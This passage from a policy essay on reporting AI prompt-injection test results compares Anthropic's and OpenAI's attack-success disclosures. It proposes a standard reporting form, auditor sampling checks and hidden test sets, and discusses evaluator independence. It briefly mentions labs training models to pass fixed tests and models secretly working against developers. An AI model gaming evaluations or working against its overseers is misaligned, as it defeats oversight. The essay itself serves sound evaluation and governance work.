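| Attempts | Up to 15 | Up to 15 |
| Success check | The benchmark's own | The benchmark's own |
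| Raw counts and uncertainty | 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios | 1,810 attacks; number of scenarios blank |
| Result without safeguards | 2.0% | Blank |
| Result with safeguards | Blank | 8.5%; type of safeguards blank |
| Prior exposure to the attacks | Blank | Blank |
| Changes since the last report | New benchmark, with reasons | Two older tests dropped; final Connectors score blank |
| Who ran it | Gray Swan | OpenAI reports it, using Gray Swan's attacks |

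The most important blanks are in the two rows on safeguards. Anthropic reports only the result without safeguards and OpenAI only the result with them, so a buyer can't compare the two labs in either row. Each lab could fix this by running the test both ways, as Anthropic already does for its own coding, computer-use and browser tests.

A yes or no would fill the field on prior exposure, although a yes would also need details of which attacks and which models.

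Anthropic's counts still don't show how attack success varies between scenarios. An average of 2.0% over 28 scenarios could mean that attackers have a 2% chance of succeeding in every scenario, or a 56% chance in one and none in the others. In the second case, a buyer would need to know which scenario it was. A list of 28 rates, each with a short description such as "email assistant", would show this without revealing any attacks.

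The choice of test also affects how complete a card looks, as Reed and colleagues found with o3. Anthropic's coding test would fill most of the form, including how Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, while OpenAI's internal test with GPT-Red would fill less of it.

A good form would require labs to fill in every field with a result, "not measured", or "withheld" and a reason. A lab that wanted to hide a bad result would then have to admit to withholding it or make a false statement, and a regulator could act on a false statement more easily than on an omission.

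### Checking the entries

Labs can fill in every field and still report wrong numbers. One way to check the numbers is to use outside evaluators who meet a shared standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published such a standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations.

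Critics doubt that the standard guarantees independence. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of the forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through their staff and donors. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor of the tested lab owns part of their organisation, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

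More disclosure would fix most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman also raises the harder problem that a lab can stop inviting an evaluator who criticises it. Wijk and colleagues felt a similar pressure when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. Evaluators can disclose that pressure, but they can't remove it while labs choose who gets access.

In September, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which covers evaluators who work inside labs. The forum asks labs to use several organisations that keep full editorial control over their findings. The labs must not own or govern these organisations, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. These conditions are stricter than AEF-1 on ownership, if Bak-Coleman's account of AEF-1 is right. They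 could also exclude a security company that sells protective software to the labs it tests.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove each of a lab's safety claims and publish the results. The principles are meant for the risk that models secretly work against their developers, but the same approach would also work for claims about attack rates.

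Checking a lab's reported attack success rate need not be expensive. Suppose a lab claims that 0.5% of attempts succeed, and an auditor makes one fresh attempt of the same kind in each of 100 scenarios, rejecting the claim if at least three succeed. If the true rate were 5%, the auditor would reject the claim about 88% of the time. If the lab's figure were correct, the auditor would reject it only about 1.4% of the time. The calculation assumes that the auditor's scenarios and attacks are about as hard as the lab's, so the lab must first describe its test in enough detail for the auditor to match it.

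Somebody also has to choose and pay the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund them. It overstates the problem in saying that safety claims still rely entirely on labs' own tests or on evaluators the labs select. FAR.AI ranked four labs' models under identical conditions, and Anthropic's cards include Gray Swan's results for rivals' models. But those tests can't reveal much about an unreleased model or a lab's internal records.

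An audit's strength depends on how much access the assessor has. The consultancy RockCyber summarises a proposal for four levels of assurance. The lowest is a baseline for leading developers, and the second is a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top two are not yet feasible. RockCyber advises buyers to ask whether an assessor saw non-public information or only read the vendor's marketing. The same question is also worth asking of any agent maker that advertises an independent test.

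Audit firms want standards for auditors too. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises the White House's AI accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves labs considerable freedom to decide when it is appropriate.

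Auditors in Illinois will check whether labs follow their own frameworks. If a lab promised in its framework to use a reporting form, auditors could check whether it did, but the lab would have little reason to make that promise voluntarily.

### Objections to a standard test

Labs may train their models to pass a fixed test without making them more secure in real use. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests. A lab could get a similar result without cheating, by training on attacks that resemble those in the benchmark.

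Hidden tests make it harder for labs to train their models on the test. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Tests are harder to keep hidden with closed models, which run on the lab's own computers. A tester has to send the attacks there, and the lab could save them and train on them. The tester therefore needs either a contract that forbids this or new attacks for each round.

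A tester could also divide a new set of scenarios at random, publish half and keep the rest secret. With enough scenarios, the two halves would be about equally hard. If later models then resisted 99% of the published attacks but only 90% of the secret ones, the lab had probably trained on the published half or something very similar. This comparison would not detect a lab that trained on both halves, so the tester would still need to replace the secret half regularly.

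Hidden tests are harder for outsiders to judge than published ones. STREAM's requirement to publish a sample question is a reasonable compromise, since one attack shows outsiders what the test is like but gives labs little to train on.

Saturation is less of a problem for a standard reporting form than for a required benchmark. Labs can change the attacks and still report the same fields, such as the number of attempts and the type of safeguards, because that information is useful whichever attacks they use.

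But a reporting form alone won't make figures comparable. The labs would also need to use the same test, or at least the same attacker goals, number of attempts and definition of success. Whenever the test changed, they would need to run the old and new versions together.

### Objections about attackers and cost

Detailed reports might help attackers. The form leaves out the most dangerous details, such as a planted instruction that still works or the exact threshold at which a filter blocks a message. Attackers might still use the scenario-level rates to decide which kind of agent to try first.

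Sidhpurwala and colleagues draw on the history of open-source software, where they say people found and fixed flaws faster because the code was public. They propose publishing a system's design and general hazards, but sharing working attacks only with trusted parties. They work at Red Hat, whose business is built on open-source software, so they have reason to favour openness. The comparison is also imperfect. Flaws in models are usually harder to repair completely than flaws in code, which is a good reason to keep successful attacks private for longer.

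A lab could privately give regulators the attacks, transcripts and filter settings, and publish the completed form with a statement from someone who had checked it against that material. Labs might move inconvenient results into the private version. To prevent that, a regulator could require every field to be public and let labs withhold only the supporting evidence.

Small developers have the best case against a mandatory form. Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 took 32,000 attempts for one surface across all settings, far more than a start-up with one email agent needs. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest generating reports automatically, which would reduce paperwork, but someone would still have to design and run the attacks.

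Exempting small developers would be a mistake, because makers of business agents already publish less about safety than the labs do. Partnership on AI's draft lets disclosures vary with a company's size and its exposure to AI, and attack tests could work the same way. A start-up might test 30 scenarios with ten attempts each, with and without safeguards, or 600 attempts in total. If no attack succeeded with safeguards on, the start-up could report zero, with an upper bound of about 10% on the share of similar scenarios that an attacker could break in ten attempts. Buyers could see from the bound that this zero was much weaker evidence than a large lab's zero from thousands of scenarios.
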